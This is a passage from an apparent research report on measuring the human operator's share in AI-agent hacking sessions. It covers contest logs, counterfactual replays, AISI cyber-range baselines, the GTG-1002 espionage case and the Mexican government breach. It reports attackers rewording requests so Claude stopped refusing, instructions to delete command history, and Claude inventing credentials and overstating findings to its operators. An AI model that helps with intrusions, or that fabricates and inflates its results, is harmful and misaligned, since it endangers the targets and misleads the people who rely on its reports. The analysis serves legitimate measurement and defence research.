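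The model also found "blind iteration" in 26 conversations, and the study reports that this was especially common in the AI-dependent ones. This is odd, because a conversation of one or two rounds leaves little room for repeated attempts. The study doesn't define the label, but it may include retries the AI made within a single response.

Two people checked the labels by jointly reviewing 15 of the conversations, and they agreed with the model on 12. With so few conversations, the 95% confidence interval for that 80% runs from about 55% to 93%. Working together and seeing the model's labels may also have made the reviewers more likely to agree with it. Each should have labelled the conversations separately before seeing the model's answers. The coder in the campus contest study needed about an hour per log, including work on the codebook. At that pace, one person could have labelled all 48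 conversations by hand in little more than a working week.

### Tools that teams didn't declare

The study counts a team as using an AI tool if the team's logs mention it. But a team may mention a model it hardly used, or leave out one that solved the hardest step. A participant might get the answer from a second chatbot in another window and then guide the declared model towards it, and in the submitted log this guidance would look like the participant's own good judgement.

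CSAW banned public solutions and outside code, but the log check catches only careless violations. If a team reads a published solution and then leads the model through the same steps, the log accurately records what happened in the session. The organisers would need a screen recording or an interview to find out how the team knew what to ask.

Randomised trials have the same problem in the control group, which is meant to work without AI. Paskov and colleagues point out that AI tools are now so common in everyday work that it is hard to define such a group and to keep AI out of it. If a participant secretly used a personal account, the trial's own chat logs would not record it. METR caught its few cases of forbidden AI use only because it had screen recordings. If some of RAND's control group used AI, the trial would probably underestimate uplift.

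### Completeness, burden and behaviour under recording

A trial can usually produce a more complete record than a contest that relies on submissions, because the researchers know who took part and can automatically log their use of the approved AI tool, including failed attempts. But CSAW let teams use their own tools and agents, so its traces include ways of working that a single approved chatbot would have prevented. Neither method captures work done outside the recorded tools.

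Recording everything is feasible for large groups, but the amount of data grows quickly. SRI, a research institute that studied hackers' cognitive biases, collected commands, keyboard activity, network data, surveys and screen recordings in online contests with 187 participants from 32 countries. IARPA's *Guarding Against Malicious Biased Threats (GAMBiT) HSR2* (2025), which describes data from the US research agency's hacking experiment, lists 2.1 terabytes for 20 people who each worked two eight-hour days, or about 6.6 gigabytes per person per hour. At the same rate, recording RAND's 157 participants for eight hours each would produce about 8 terabytes. That is easy enough to store, but the recordings would last more than 1,250 hours, almost nine times as much video as METR's labellers watched.

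CSAW moved much of this work to the teams, who had to save logs, organise code and explain their decisions, though the organisers still had to read everything. This approach means less work for researchers, but participants with little time or messy records are the most likely to drop out, and their sessions may differ from the rest.

It also gives participants more reason to change their behaviour. In 2025, a CSAW team's score was 50% creativity, 20% presentation and only 30% solving challenges. Judges rewarded systematic debugging and clear explanations of decisions, so a team might write out its reasons more fully than usual or tidy its prompts. Autonomous or customised systems could earn a bonus of up to 25% for detailed logs, even if they solved nothing. The bonus probably encouraged some teams to submit failed attempts, which are useful. But it might have discouraged an operator from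 stepping in when the agent was stuck, so the logs could show fewer interventions than the same person would make at work.

Participants in a trial have less reason to impress anyone, but knowing that researchers may read their messages could still affect how they behave. After a refusal, some might give up sooner than a criminal would, and others might persist because they have permission to attack the target. Neither RAND's summary nor Xi and colleagues report a test of these effects.

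A future contest could at least measure how selectively teams submit their logs. The organisers could route all access to the AI models they provide through a server that stores every conversation, as the assistant in the campus contest did, and still ask teams to submit their own logs. If a team submits 4 conversations and the server holds 15, the other 11 show what the team left out. The server would also record the attempts of teams that never submit anything. Teams could still secretly use another AI tool, so the organisers might also record the screens of a random sample of teams.

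## A contestant's rating of 24 interventions: linking acts to outcomes

A complete session record, such as CSAW asked for, shows when a person stepped in but not whether stepping in helped. One contestant tried to judge this afterwards by reading the full conversation logs, and published a table rating every message they had sent, 24 interventions in all. The contestant was a software engineer with no cybersecurity experience who had entered a beginners' CTF at MWC, a trade show in Barcelona, mainly to test a coding agent called Pi on an unfamiliar subject.

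The contestant judged that about 4 of the 24 interventions were counterproductive. They also found that the agent had solved the last two phases of the contest entirely by itself.

### How far to trust the ratings

The ratings come from one person at one event. Changing a single rating would move the counterproductive share by about 4 percentage points. The contestant rated their own messages knowing how each phase had ended, so they may have blamed a message for the trouble that followed it, even if it was sensible when they sent it.

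Although the agent solved two phases alone, the earlier steering may have been necessary. The agent may still have been using information or advice from earlier messages, and the last phases may have suited it better.

A bigger problem is that calling a message "counterproductive" means the agent would have done better without it, and nobody saw the session run without it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that someone reading only a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that happened alongside it. They cite a list of 14 failure types drawn from 150 traces, whose creators found that verification failures were also frequent in successful runs.

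### What a code for effect must specify

Most codes in the studies described so far label the type of act, such as a correction. A code for effect labels what the act changed, and it needs four parts. This is how they would apply to the manual command in the invented lab session from the start, in which the operator unpacked an archive at minute 46:

| Part | What the coder records | Example |
|---|---|---|
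| State before the act | What the agent was doing and whether it was making progress | The agent had skipped the archive |
| Act | The type of intervention and its content | The operator unpacked the archive by hand |
| Next milestone | The next progress that the trace can prove | The agent found the unpacked files at minute 50 |
| Window | How long after the act a milestone still counts | 10 minutes, so this one counts |

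The length of the window strongly affects which acts get credit for the files. The operator had also redirected the agent to the file server at minute 23 and corrected its false claim at minute 37. With a 10-minute window, only the manual command gets credit. A 15-minute window adds the correction, and a 30-minute window adds the redirection. The redirection was probably essential, since the files were on that server, but a window long enough to include it will also include acts that made no difference. Researchers should try several windows and report whether the result changes. They might also measure the window in agent commands, because one slow scan can take ten minutes.

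Coders should choose the milestones before reading the trace, or they may pick whatever happened to follow an intervention. Lovelace and colleagues prepared their checklists in advance from at least two independent published solutions to each target, and accepted other valid routes to the same point.

Their definition of a stall is a good starting point for coding the agent's state. An agent has stalled if it goes for a sustained period without producing a new finding or trying a meaningfully different approach. Changing only a username or a command option doesn't count as a different approach.

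Each rating should also measure only one thing. *Sentry* (2026) tests a system that automatically steps in when an AI agent runs into trouble. It uses separate labels for whether the agent needed an intervention, whether it recovered, and whether the message was helpful. Separate labels are useful because an agent can recover after a useless message or ignore a good one.

In that study, the researchers mixed points where the system had intervened with points where it hadn't. The annotators first saw only what had happened before each point and couldn't tell whether the system had intervened there. They later judged recovery from what the agent did next, without seeing an automated verifier's verdict on whether the problem was resolved. A second rater could do the same with the Barcelona logs, using the text before each of the 24 messages and before 24 moments when the contestant sent nothing.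 This would reduce hindsight bias, but it wouldn't show that a message caused a recovery.

Recording why an intervention seemed harmful would also help. *HAS-Bench* (2026), which varies how much a simulated person takes part in an agent's work, examines 13 tasks that succeeded at one level of involvement but failed at a higher one. It separates premature interventions from redundant or distracting ones. For example, an operator might tell an agent to leave a server just before its scan finishes, or repeat an instruction the agent is already following. But agents don't always get the same result twice, so some of the 13 tasks might have failed on a second run even without the extra involvement.

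### When help goes to the sessions that need it

Operators tend to step in when the agent is stuck, so a researcher who skips these codes and simply compares sessions with and without an intervention can get a badly wrong result. This error, confounding by need, is like comparing hospital patients with people at home and concluding that hospitals make people ill.

These invented figures cover 200 sessions, half on easy targets and half on hard ones:

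| Targets | Success without intervention | Success with intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Hard | 2 of 20 (10%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All | 74 of 100 (74%) | 43 of 100 (43%) |

Sessions with an intervention succeeded more often on both kinds of target, but the pooled figures make interventions look harmful. The pooled success rate was 31 points lower with intervention because 80% of those sessions were on hard targets, compared with 20% of sessions without intervention. If both groups had the same even mix of targets, the success rate would be 62.5% with intervention and 50% without.

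*AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) offers some evidence that people do direct their help this way. People watched a solver, the "student", work on brain teasers and could send it messages. They intervened on 74% of all questions but on only 37% of those the student would have got right unaided. Only six of the 30 questions were in that second group, so the 37% is rough, but it also suggests that a fair amount of help was unnecessary. When people were given full information, their intervention rate on those six questions barely changed, from 37% to 40%, while AI helpers given full information stopped intervening on them.

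Separating easy targets from hard ones solves the problem in the invented table only because nothing else differs between the groups. Real sessions can differ even on the same target. The comparison will probably underestimate the benefit of help if the operator steps in only after the agent has been stuck for an hour, and overestimate it if the operator steps in mainly after seeing a promising result.

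Session length also affects the number of interventions, since an operator has little time to intervene when the agent succeeds in three minutes and many chances when it struggles for five hours. A study that counts interventions per session will therefore tend to find more of them in failures. A fairer comparison takes sessions that reach the same point, such as ten minutes without a new finding, and compares those in which the operator acts at that point with those in which the operator waits. Even then, the operator may have had a reason to act that the trace doesn't show.

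### Continuing a saved session with and without the act

A stronger test is to save the session just before the intervention and continue it many times. The saved copy must include the agent's conversation and the state of every machine involved. Researchers restore the copy for each run and carry out the intervention in only half the runs. Because every run starts from the same state, the operator's reasons for stepping in no longer affect the comparison.

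The estimated effect is the success rate with the act minus the success rate without it. If 14 of 20 runs succeed with the act and 8 of 20 without, the estimate is 70% − 40% = 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 59 percentage points. With 100 runs on each side and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to between 17 and 43.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, applied this method to 62 failed runs of agents handling tasks such as refunds and product recalls in a simulated back office for an online shop. An AI model read each failed run and chose one action to replace. The researchers restored the state before that action, carried out the replacement and ran the original agent from there five times. They also ran five continuations with the agent's original action and subtracted their success rate from that of the replacement runs. The highest-scoring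 of the 13 models tested raised the success rate by 51 points.

The subtraction is essential because an operator who steps into a failing session and then sees it succeed could easily take credit for a recovery that would have happened anyway. When the researchers went back to a random step and repeated the agent's own action, 27.7% of continuations succeeded, although every original run had failed.

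This chance of recovery also varied within a single run. In one example, repeating the agent's own action led to success in none of five continuations from step 34, three of five from step 42 and one of five from step 43. One model proposed a different refund at step 42, and all five continuations then failed. The model's input included the whole run and its failed outcome, but its advice still seems to have made things worse.

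The study also gives a reason not to rely too much on agreement between raters. The models that most often chose the same step as the others were not always the best at repairing the failure, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.43. Even if a second rater agreed with the first on the Barcelona messages, that would not show that their ratings were right.

In these results, AI models intervened in office tasks, and each model could replace only one action and could not explain the change to the agent. This is closer to a manual command than to a redirection. No published study seems to replay human interventions in hacking sessions this way. The supervised retry in the campus contest study would have been a good candidate because it involved only a few interventions.

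### What the comparison run should contain

Leaving out the intervention is harder than it sounds. *Bridge Evidence* (2026) similarly deletes one document from a search agent's list of results and replays everything after that point. It reports that how useful a document appeared did not predict how much it affected the agent's work.

To remove a manual command, researchers have to restore the machine as well as delete the record. If they deleted the minute-46 command from the log but left the archive unpacked, the agent would still find the files and the command would look useless.

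An operator's message can help merely by making the agent continue. If the agent has stopped to wait for an answer, a session with no message always fails. Researchers should add a third set of runs in which the operator sends something neutral, such as "please continue". If the real message produces 70% success, the neutral one 60% and silence 0%, most of the benefit came from restarting the agent rather than the operator's idea.

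Researchers must also decide how to handle the operator's later messages. The original messages may make no sense if the agent has taken a different path. Leaving them out measures the value of one intervention followed by no further help. That question is clear, but it doesn't quite match the session, in which the operator sent more messages.

Interventions can depend on each other too. Suppose a session succeeds 80% of the time with both a redirection and a correction, but 20% of the time with only one or neither. Removing either act lowers the success rate by 60 percentage points, so adding the two effects gives 120 points, twice their combined effect. The survey *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes methods that use Shapley values to account for this dependence. A Shapley value is an event's average contribution over every order in which the events could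 be added. In this example, each act gets 30 points.

### Cost, randomness and imperfect copies

Testing all 24 of the Barcelona interventions with 20 runs on each side would take 960 runs. The newer version of PentestGPT averaged $3.60 per run on one of its practice targets, so 960 runs at that price would cost about $3,500. A small contest could afford this, and continuations that start late in a session should cost less than full runs. Harder targets and stronger models can cost far more. Canale and Soulis used small models as the agents because frontier models would have taken 10 to 100 times as much computing.

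Using only a few runs saves money but makes the results unreliable. An agent with a true success rate of 60% will succeed in five out of five runs about 8% of the time. *RESCUE* (2026), which applies the same method to robots, therefore uses a cautious lower estimate of the success rate instead of the raw fraction. Researchers can also choose sessions where the result has room to get better or worse. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), for example, limits its intervention experiments to tasks that agents complete between 20% and 80% of the time.

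The saved copy may also be incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in an environment where tools sometimes fail at random, using a fixed set of actions instead of an AI model. They restored five copies from each of 24 saved states. Copies of the same state always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. This happened because the saved states left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. When the researchers saved that position too, every copy matched the original run.

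Neither comparing the copies only with each other nor checking the final score, which never changed, would have revealed this error. A study of success rates doesn't need exact copies, only copies that succeed as often as the original session would have. But researchers should test whether they do by continuing some sessions from the live state and some from a restored copy, with no intervention in either.

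### Sessions that cannot be restored

Researchers can usually restore an isolated lab built from virtual machines. A client's network is harder to restore because other people keep using it and some actions can't be undone. External services may change, and a company may update or withdraw the model. A text log also lacks much of the hidden state, so even a complete transcript isn't enough to rerun a real intrusion.

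One alternative is to compare whole sessions. *ProSoftArena* (2026) compared agents on the same code-editor tasks when they worked alone, when a person could take over, and when they could ask a person for help. For one model, human takeovers raised success on one group of tasks from 6.7% to 66.7% and cut the average number of steps from 44.6 to 12.5. Letting the agent ask for help made much less difference, mainly because it rarely asked.

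The tasks were the same, so their difficulty can't explain the gain. But the result doesn't show which takeovers mattered. The person may have corrected one mistake and handed back control, or may have done the hardest part of the task.

In a lab, researchers could also have the operator write messages as usual while the software withholds a random half of them for ten minutes. The operator would have wanted to step in either way, so the agent's need for help would no longer distort the comparison between delivered and withheld messages. Operators would have to agree to this beforehand, and some would no doubt find it frustrating. It would also be unsafe on a real network, where a withheld message might be an order to stop.

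### An operator who only runs commands

The Barcelona contestant influenced the session mainly through messages. By contrast, the operator of the older PentestGPT in Lovelace and colleagues' September 2026 study ran every command but never changed the plan.

In one trial, on a practice target called Bob, the model completed 7 of 14 subtasks in 32 reasoning cycles before it stalled. It spent about six of those cycles on variations of one idea. In another trial, on a target called Tr0ll, the model had already found the password it needed but failed to identify it, and spent roughly ten cycles guessing passwords. An operator free to redirect the agent might have ended either loop with one sentence.

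The operator in these trials typed every command but chose neither the targets nor the methods. The human share would be 100% if measured by commands and 0% if measured by those choices. The amount an operator types therefore doesn't show how much they decided, and even one short message can change the whole session.

The operator still had a little discretion. Anyone who ended a failing command before the 30-minute limit had to tell the model why, and that explanation might have helped the model choose its next step. A fixed rule, such as stopping after 50 identical errors, would remove most of this influence.

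The newer version of PentestGPT works without an operator, and it completed all 14 subtasks in every valid trial on both targets. It also used a different model, software and kind of memory, so this result doesn't show that removing the operator helped. Lovelace and colleagues don't credit any one of these changes with the improvement.

### Baselines with no operator

To measure what an operator adds, researchers need to know how well the agent does alone. The autonomous agents that attempted the campus contest's challenges provided one baseline. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provides a more recent one by testing agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks.

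AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results from the institute's hardest cyber range, a well-protected company network with no deliberately planted way in. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, writes that the agents received only their objective. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

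GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12 without an operator, so a study that added one would have to look for savings in time or cost. It would also need many runs, because the model's unaided runs varied widely. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, but one took only 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. A single six-hour run with an operator would seem to save more than nine hours compared with the median, even though one unaided run was faster.

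An easier range, where the agent partly succeeds unaided, may be better for measuring an operator's contribution. AISI found that on a range called The Last Ones, Claude Mythos Preview working unaided succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. An operator could improve both figures, and the steps would serve as milestones. Because the model sometimes succeeds alone, one assisted success would be weak evidence that the operator helped.

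A baseline applies only to the conditions in which researchers measured it. For AISI's baseline, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the agents a better starting position than intended. The baseline also has to use the same model as the operator. Comparing an operator using GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol running alone would credit the operator with the newer model's ability.

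Researchers also differ on what counts as having no operator. *Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes an agent that came fifth in a contest for AI agents, with 38 of 45 flags and "without any manual intervention". But 0ca watched for agents that had stopped and encouraged them to try new approaches. Each of those messages was an intervention, even if it contained no security knowledge. Even restarting an agent without advice can greatly increase its chance of success. If an agent succeeds in 30% of independent attempts, three attempts give it a 66% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7^3).

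AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker on its hardest range, but Zorz reports that the institute thinks human steering might improve the results. Researchers could test this with AISI's existing evaluation tool. According to *Agent Intervention*, a guide to the tool, an operator can connect to a running session, interrupt the agent and redirect it, and the transcript records every intervention. They could run the same range with and without an operator and keep both sets of traces in the same format.

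## Anthropic's espionage report and the Mexican breach: estimating the AI's share

Researchers can't rerun a real intrusion with and without its operator, so they have to estimate the AI's contribution from whatever records survive. Two such estimates are widely quoted. Anthropic reported that its model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. Gambit Security, a company that investigated a breach of Mexican government agencies, attributed about 75% of the remote commands to Claude Code. These percentages are shares of different totals, tactical work and remote commands, so they aren't directly comparable.

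### What Anthropic's estimate covers

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic calls the group responsible GTG-1002 and believes the Chinese state sponsored it. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Its operators had built a program that divided each attack into small tasks, passed them to instances of Claude Code and combined the results.

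Anthropic estimates in its report that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of "all tactical work" and that people's direct involvement was 10 to 20 percent of "total effort". Anthropic says it analysed the speed of the operation, the volume of requests and patterns of activity. It doesn't define tactical work or publish a count of tasks, commands or hours, so readers can't recalculate the estimate.

The two percentages add up to 100%, but they probably don't describe the same split, because one measures tactical work and the other measures total effort. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, says that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part of the system. Suppose a campaign involves 100 hours of tactical work, of which the AI does 85, and people spend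 another 40 hours building the framework and choosing targets. The AI then does 85% of the tactical work but only 61% of the total (85 of 140 hours).

The total also changed as people repeated the estimate. Anthropic published a shorter web page alongside the report, and a letter from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) invited the company to testify. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, gave two more versions of the estimate at a hearing in December 2025, recorded in the committee's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026).

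| Where the figure appears | What the AI did 80–90% of |
|---|---|
| Full report | All tactical work |
| Web page | The campaign |
| Committee's letter | The tactical workload |
| Graham's spoken testimony | Work that previously required people |
| Graham's written testimony | The campaign's tasks |

An estimate of the AI's share of the whole campaign should include the framework and the choice of targets, but an estimate of its share of tactical work can leave them out. The AI's share of tasks also depends on how finely someone divides the work. Scanning a network may count as one task, or as hundreds if each machine is counted separately.

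Some later descriptions leave out almost all of the human operator's role. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026) write in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* that Anthropic had reported a "fully automated" attack "with limited human intervention". Klein had told CyberScoop that the attack still needed a human operator and that Anthropic had therefore not called it fully automatic.

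In written testimony, Graham also estimates that Claude did the work of a 10-person team managed by one operator. By headcount, the AI's share is 10 of 11, or 91%. This is useful for thinking about how many people an attacker would otherwise have to hire, but it depends on how fast the imagined team works and doesn't show who made the decisions.

### What Anthropic could and couldn't see

The evidence shows more clearly that the agent often ran unattended than what share of the work it did. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second, which is too fast for anyone to have approved each one. (Anthropic originally reported thousands of requests per second on its web page and corrected this the next day.) But 5,000 requests at two per second would take only about 42 minutes, so we can infer little from such a burst about how people spent the rest of the week.

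A request count also can't measure human work, because every request is a use of Claude. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only Claude usage. If an operator tested a password by hand or spent a morning reading stolen documents, the company's records wouldn't show it. The group may also have used other AI models, so including the unrecorded work could raise or lower the AI's share.

Klein's account of the group's working hours suggests that people supervised the agent fairly closely. The usage logs show activity mostly between 9 a.m. and 6 p.m., with none at weekends. If the agent could have run for days unattended, the group would have had little reason to stop it in the evening. One likely explanation is that the agent regularly needed approval to continue and then waited for someone to return to work.

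### A few decisions and a few minutes

The Anthropic report lists three such approvals. People decided whether to move from exploring a target to attacking it, whether to use stolen credentials to reach further systems, and which data to take and keep. They also chose the targets. The web page gives a figure of "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign".

It isn't clear whether a "campaign" here means the whole operation or the attack on one target. The full report refers to separate contexts for "each active campaign" when Claude worked on several targets at once, which suggests that each target was its own campaign. At four to six decisions per target, 30 completed attacks would have involved 120 to 180 decisions. Most of the attacks failed, so the real number was probably lower, but it could still be far more than six.

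If a decision is called critical because the agent had to stop for a person, counting only critical decisions also makes the human share close to 100% by definition. The agent also made choices, such as which credentials to test on which systems, and some may have mattered just as much. A fair count requires a definition of "decision" that doesn't depend on who made it.

Anthropic doesn't report how often operators refused, so these approvals may have been careful or reflexive, as with permission prompts in ordinary coding.

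The report does give times for two examples:

| Example | Claude's time | Operator's time | Operator's share, short with short and long with long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 3–4% |
| Extracting data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 4–5% |

These shares divide the operator's minutes by the combined minutes of operator and agent. Pairing the longest human time with the shortest agent time raises the share to 14% in each example. The estimate of a 10% to 20% human share therefore probably includes work outside these examples or uses a unit other than time.

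### How to code a false claim and its correction

Anthropic found that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally invented data. It claimed to have credentials that didn't work, and it presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The report says the operators therefore had to validate all results carefully, and Graham told Congress that they lost time as a result. Anthropic does not report how many claims were false or how much time the operators lost.

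Careful validation of every result is hard to reconcile with 2 to 10 minutes of human work after hours of agent activity. Perhaps the operators checked only the results they planned to use, had Claude check its own results, or checked them outside Claude, where Anthropic couldn't see it. Each possibility would give people a different role.

A count of corrections can't separate these possibilities, so a codebook should record five things about each false claim. This is how they apply to the invented lab session from the start, in which the agent mistook sample text for the secret string:

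| Field | What the coder records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The agent's words, the time, and whether it invented or overstated the result | At minute 35, the agent reports that it has found the string, which is real text but not the answer |
| Evidence | The output or outside source that contradicts the claim | The text comes from a help page |
| Who caught it | The operator, the agent, an automatic check, a later investigator or nobody | The operator |
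| Delay | Time from the claim to the first objection | 2 minutes |
| Cost | The operator's checking time, commands that relied on the claim, and any result lost | Up to 2 minutes of checking |

The evidence needed to check a claim depends on the type of claim. A failed login can disprove a claim that a password works, and it will usually appear in the trace. A coder has to search outside the trace to establish whether a "secret" document was already public at the time. Coders should be able to answer "unresolved", because a claim without supporting output may still be true.

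The published account of GTG-1002 leaves the third field mostly blank. Anthropic says the problem "emerged during investigation", so its investigators may have found some of the false claims afterwards. An error that an investigator finds months later counts as a fault in the agent's work, but its discovery does not count as a correction by the operator. If the operator believed the claim throughout, the coder should record that nobody caught it during the session.

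Researchers who report the average delay in catching false claims should also report the share that operators never catch. Suppose an operator catches one false claim after 2 minutes and another after 10, but misses a third claim entirely. The average delay for the two caught claims is 6 minutes, which makes the operator look prompt even though one of the three false claims got through.

The number of corrections is a poor measure of an operator's skill because it also depends on how many mistakes the agent makes. An operator who catches three of five false claims makes more corrections than one who catches the only false claim in a session, even though the first operator missed two. To calculate the share of false claims an operator catches, the coder has to check all the agent's important claims, including those nobody questioned.

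The operator's work includes checking claims that turn out to be true. If an agent makes 20 claims, 5 of them false, and each takes a minute to check, the operator spends 15 of the 20 minutes checking true claims. A log that counts time only from when the operator objects would miss those 15 minutes.

### Criticism of the estimate

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher quoted by CyberScoop, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations recognise an attack. He also said the techniques were standard and that defenders could already detect them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with companies and laboratories it had agreements with.

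That reply addresses whether outsiders can confirm the attack, but not the 80% to 90% figure. Indicators might include an address the attackers used or a file they left behind, but these wouldn't show whether a person or an agent had chosen the next step.

Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, raised a more relevant objection. She credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but pointed out that outsiders didn't know how often people had intervened, where the model had invented things, or which tasks standard tools could have done anyway. The last point matters because Claude relied heavily on ordinary open-source tools. When Claude starts a network scanner, the scanner performs most of the task, as it would if a person had started it.

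Suppose a campaign has 100 tasks, of which people do 15, ordinary scanners do 30 and Claude does 55 that would once have needed a person. If the scanners' work is credited to the AI, the AI's share is 85%. If only Claude's tasks are credited to it, the share is 55% of all tasks, or 79% of the 70 that would once have needed people. Graham's spoken testimony seems to describe the last of these measures, while the report's "tactical work" could mean any of the three.

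Anthropic has since published more cases but not the missing counts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations up to August 2026, says that people generally stayed involved by setting targets and reviewing stolen data. It says AI agents did "nearly all of the work" in one large theft but gives no figure for the rest.

The same report describes a Russian espionage group whose operator intervened mainly to edit the reusable instructions behind its automated workflows. Counting interventions per session would miss most of the effect of such an edit, as it would with standing approval rules.

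### What Gambit counted in Mexico

Actual counts are available for the Mexican breach, which lasted from late December 2025 to mid-February 2026 and affected nine government agencies. Gambit described it in a blog post on February 24 and a technical report on April 10, according to Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government*. Unit 42, a security research team at Palo Alto Networks, cites the technical report as *The AI-Assisted Breach of Mexico's Government Infrastructure*.

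Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) explains that investigators recovered the records from servers the attacker controlled. It contrasts this with GTG-1002, where the evidence came only from Anthropic's monitoring of its own service. Investigators can read prompts and commands directly in recovered files, but they still have to establish whether the logs are complete and genuine.

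Hackread's *Hacker Used Claude Code, GPT-4.1 to Exfiltrate Hundreds of Millions of Mexican* quotes Gambit's inventory, which includes 1,088 individually logged prompts from the attacker and 5,317 commands the AI executed, across 34 sessions. Hackread also reports that Claude Code ran about 75% of the remote commands sent to government computers.

Sessions averaged 32 prompts and about 156 commands, or 4.9 commands per prompt (5,317 / 1,088). The attacker seems to have returned to the agent often, but the commands may have been spread unevenly across prompts. One prompt might have led to 200 commands and dozens of others to none.

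The invented lab session had 94 agent commands and 5 operator messages, or 18.8 commands per message. By this measure the lab operator was much less involved than the Mexican attacker, even though the lab operator made most of the session's choices. Refusals may also have lowered the Mexican ratio, because the attacker reworded requests that Claude declined.

### Why 17% and 75% don't contradict each other

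The log contains 1,088 prompts and 5,317 commands, so prompts make up 17% of the two combined. This percentage compares the number of instructions with the number of commands, and doesn't measure the human's share of the work. The other 83% is therefore not an estimate of the AI's share, even though it falls within Anthropic's range of 80% to 90%.

The prompts' share also depends on how the agent writes its commands. If Claude had combined them in pairs, the log would hold about 2,659 commands, and the same prompts from the attacker would make up 29% of the total. Adding the 2,597 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced from the stolen data to the original total would lower the share to 12%.

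Gambit's 75% compares commands with commands, so it is a better measure of who or what ran them. But Hackread doesn't give the total number of remote commands or explain how Gambit separated Claude's commands from the rest. If the 5,317 commands were the 75%, there would have been about 7,089 remote commands, including roughly 1,772 that Claude Code didn't run.

Even then, those 1,772 commands wouldn't necessarily be manual. Investigators found 414 custom attack scripts, and a script that Claude wrote could run many commands after the attacker started it. A coder might credit those commands to Claude as the author, to the attacker who started the script, or to neither. *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (Expert Insights, 2026) reports that the attacker combined manual techniques with AI, so the attacker probably typed some of the 1,772 by hand.

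Commands the attacker typed by hand may also be more likely to be missing from the record. Hackread reports that the attacker gave Claude a 1,084-line manual that included instructions to delete history files. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reports that Claude at one point objected to requests to delete logs and command history. If deletions removed typed commands but left the agent's session logs intact, the 75% figure would be too high.

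Some of the attacker's prompts may contain text or plans from another model. Check Point reports that the attacker used GPT-4.1's analysis to set tasks for new Claude sessions. The attacker had also saved standing instructions in a file that Claude Code loads at the start of every session. That file shaped many sessions but might add only one prompt to the count, or none if the attacker edited it directly.

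Small Wars Journal's *Dragos Documents First LLM-Assisted Strike on Water Infrastructure in Mexico* (2026) summarises an analysis of an attack during the same months on a water utility near Monterrey. Dragos, a company that protects industrial systems, examined 350 artefacts, meaning files and other traces, and found that the vast majority were malicious scripts that AI had written. Unlike the earlier counts, this one measures authorship, so a script counts once whether it ran a thousand times or never, and the file alone may not show who asked for the script.

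| Published or calculated figure | What it counts | Out of what total | Size of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 80–90% | The AI's tactical work | All tactical work | Not published |
| Anthropic's 10–20% | People's direct involvement | Total effort | Not published |
| Gambit's 75% | Remote commands run by Claude Code | All remote commands | Not given by Hackread |
| 17% from Gambit's counts | The attacker's prompts | Prompts and AI-executed commands | 6,405 |
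| Dragos's "vast majority" | AI-written scripts | Artefacts examined | 350 |

### What the agencies disputed

SC Media reports that Mexico's federal tax authority and national electoral institute both rejected the account of the breach. But Rankiteo, a site that rates organisations' cybersecurity, says the tax authority and local governments did not comment. The tax authority may have responded later. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) notes the denials but classifies the case as an actual breach because of Gambit's report and expert analysis.

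A denial doesn't change the number of commands Claude ran, because a command still counts if it fails or returns nothing useful. The denial matters more when a researcher tries to link those commands to stolen data, which requires the commands' output and, ideally, confirmation from the organisation that owns the system.

Descriptions of the breach can overstate the AI's role even if the breach happened as reported. CovertSwarm, a security company, suggests that loose wording may have blurred the difference between Claude recommending which credentials to try and Claude supplying them. A trace should separately record who provided a password, who chose to try it and who ran the login, because the answers could differ even for a single successful login.

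The number of people involved is uncertain too. Hackread and Check Point describe a single attacker, while Live Science refers to a small group. Several people could have shared the work of writing the prompts, and a count of the prompts wouldn't show this. Having several operators would affect any claim about how much one person can do with an agent.

### The same session with four human shares

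The invented lab session makes it easier to compare these measures because all its events are known.

| Measure | Calculation | Human share | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All commands | 6 / (6 + 94) | 6% | How much of the command work did the operator do by hand? |
| Elapsed time | 24 / 60 | 40% | How much of the hour needed the operator's attention? |
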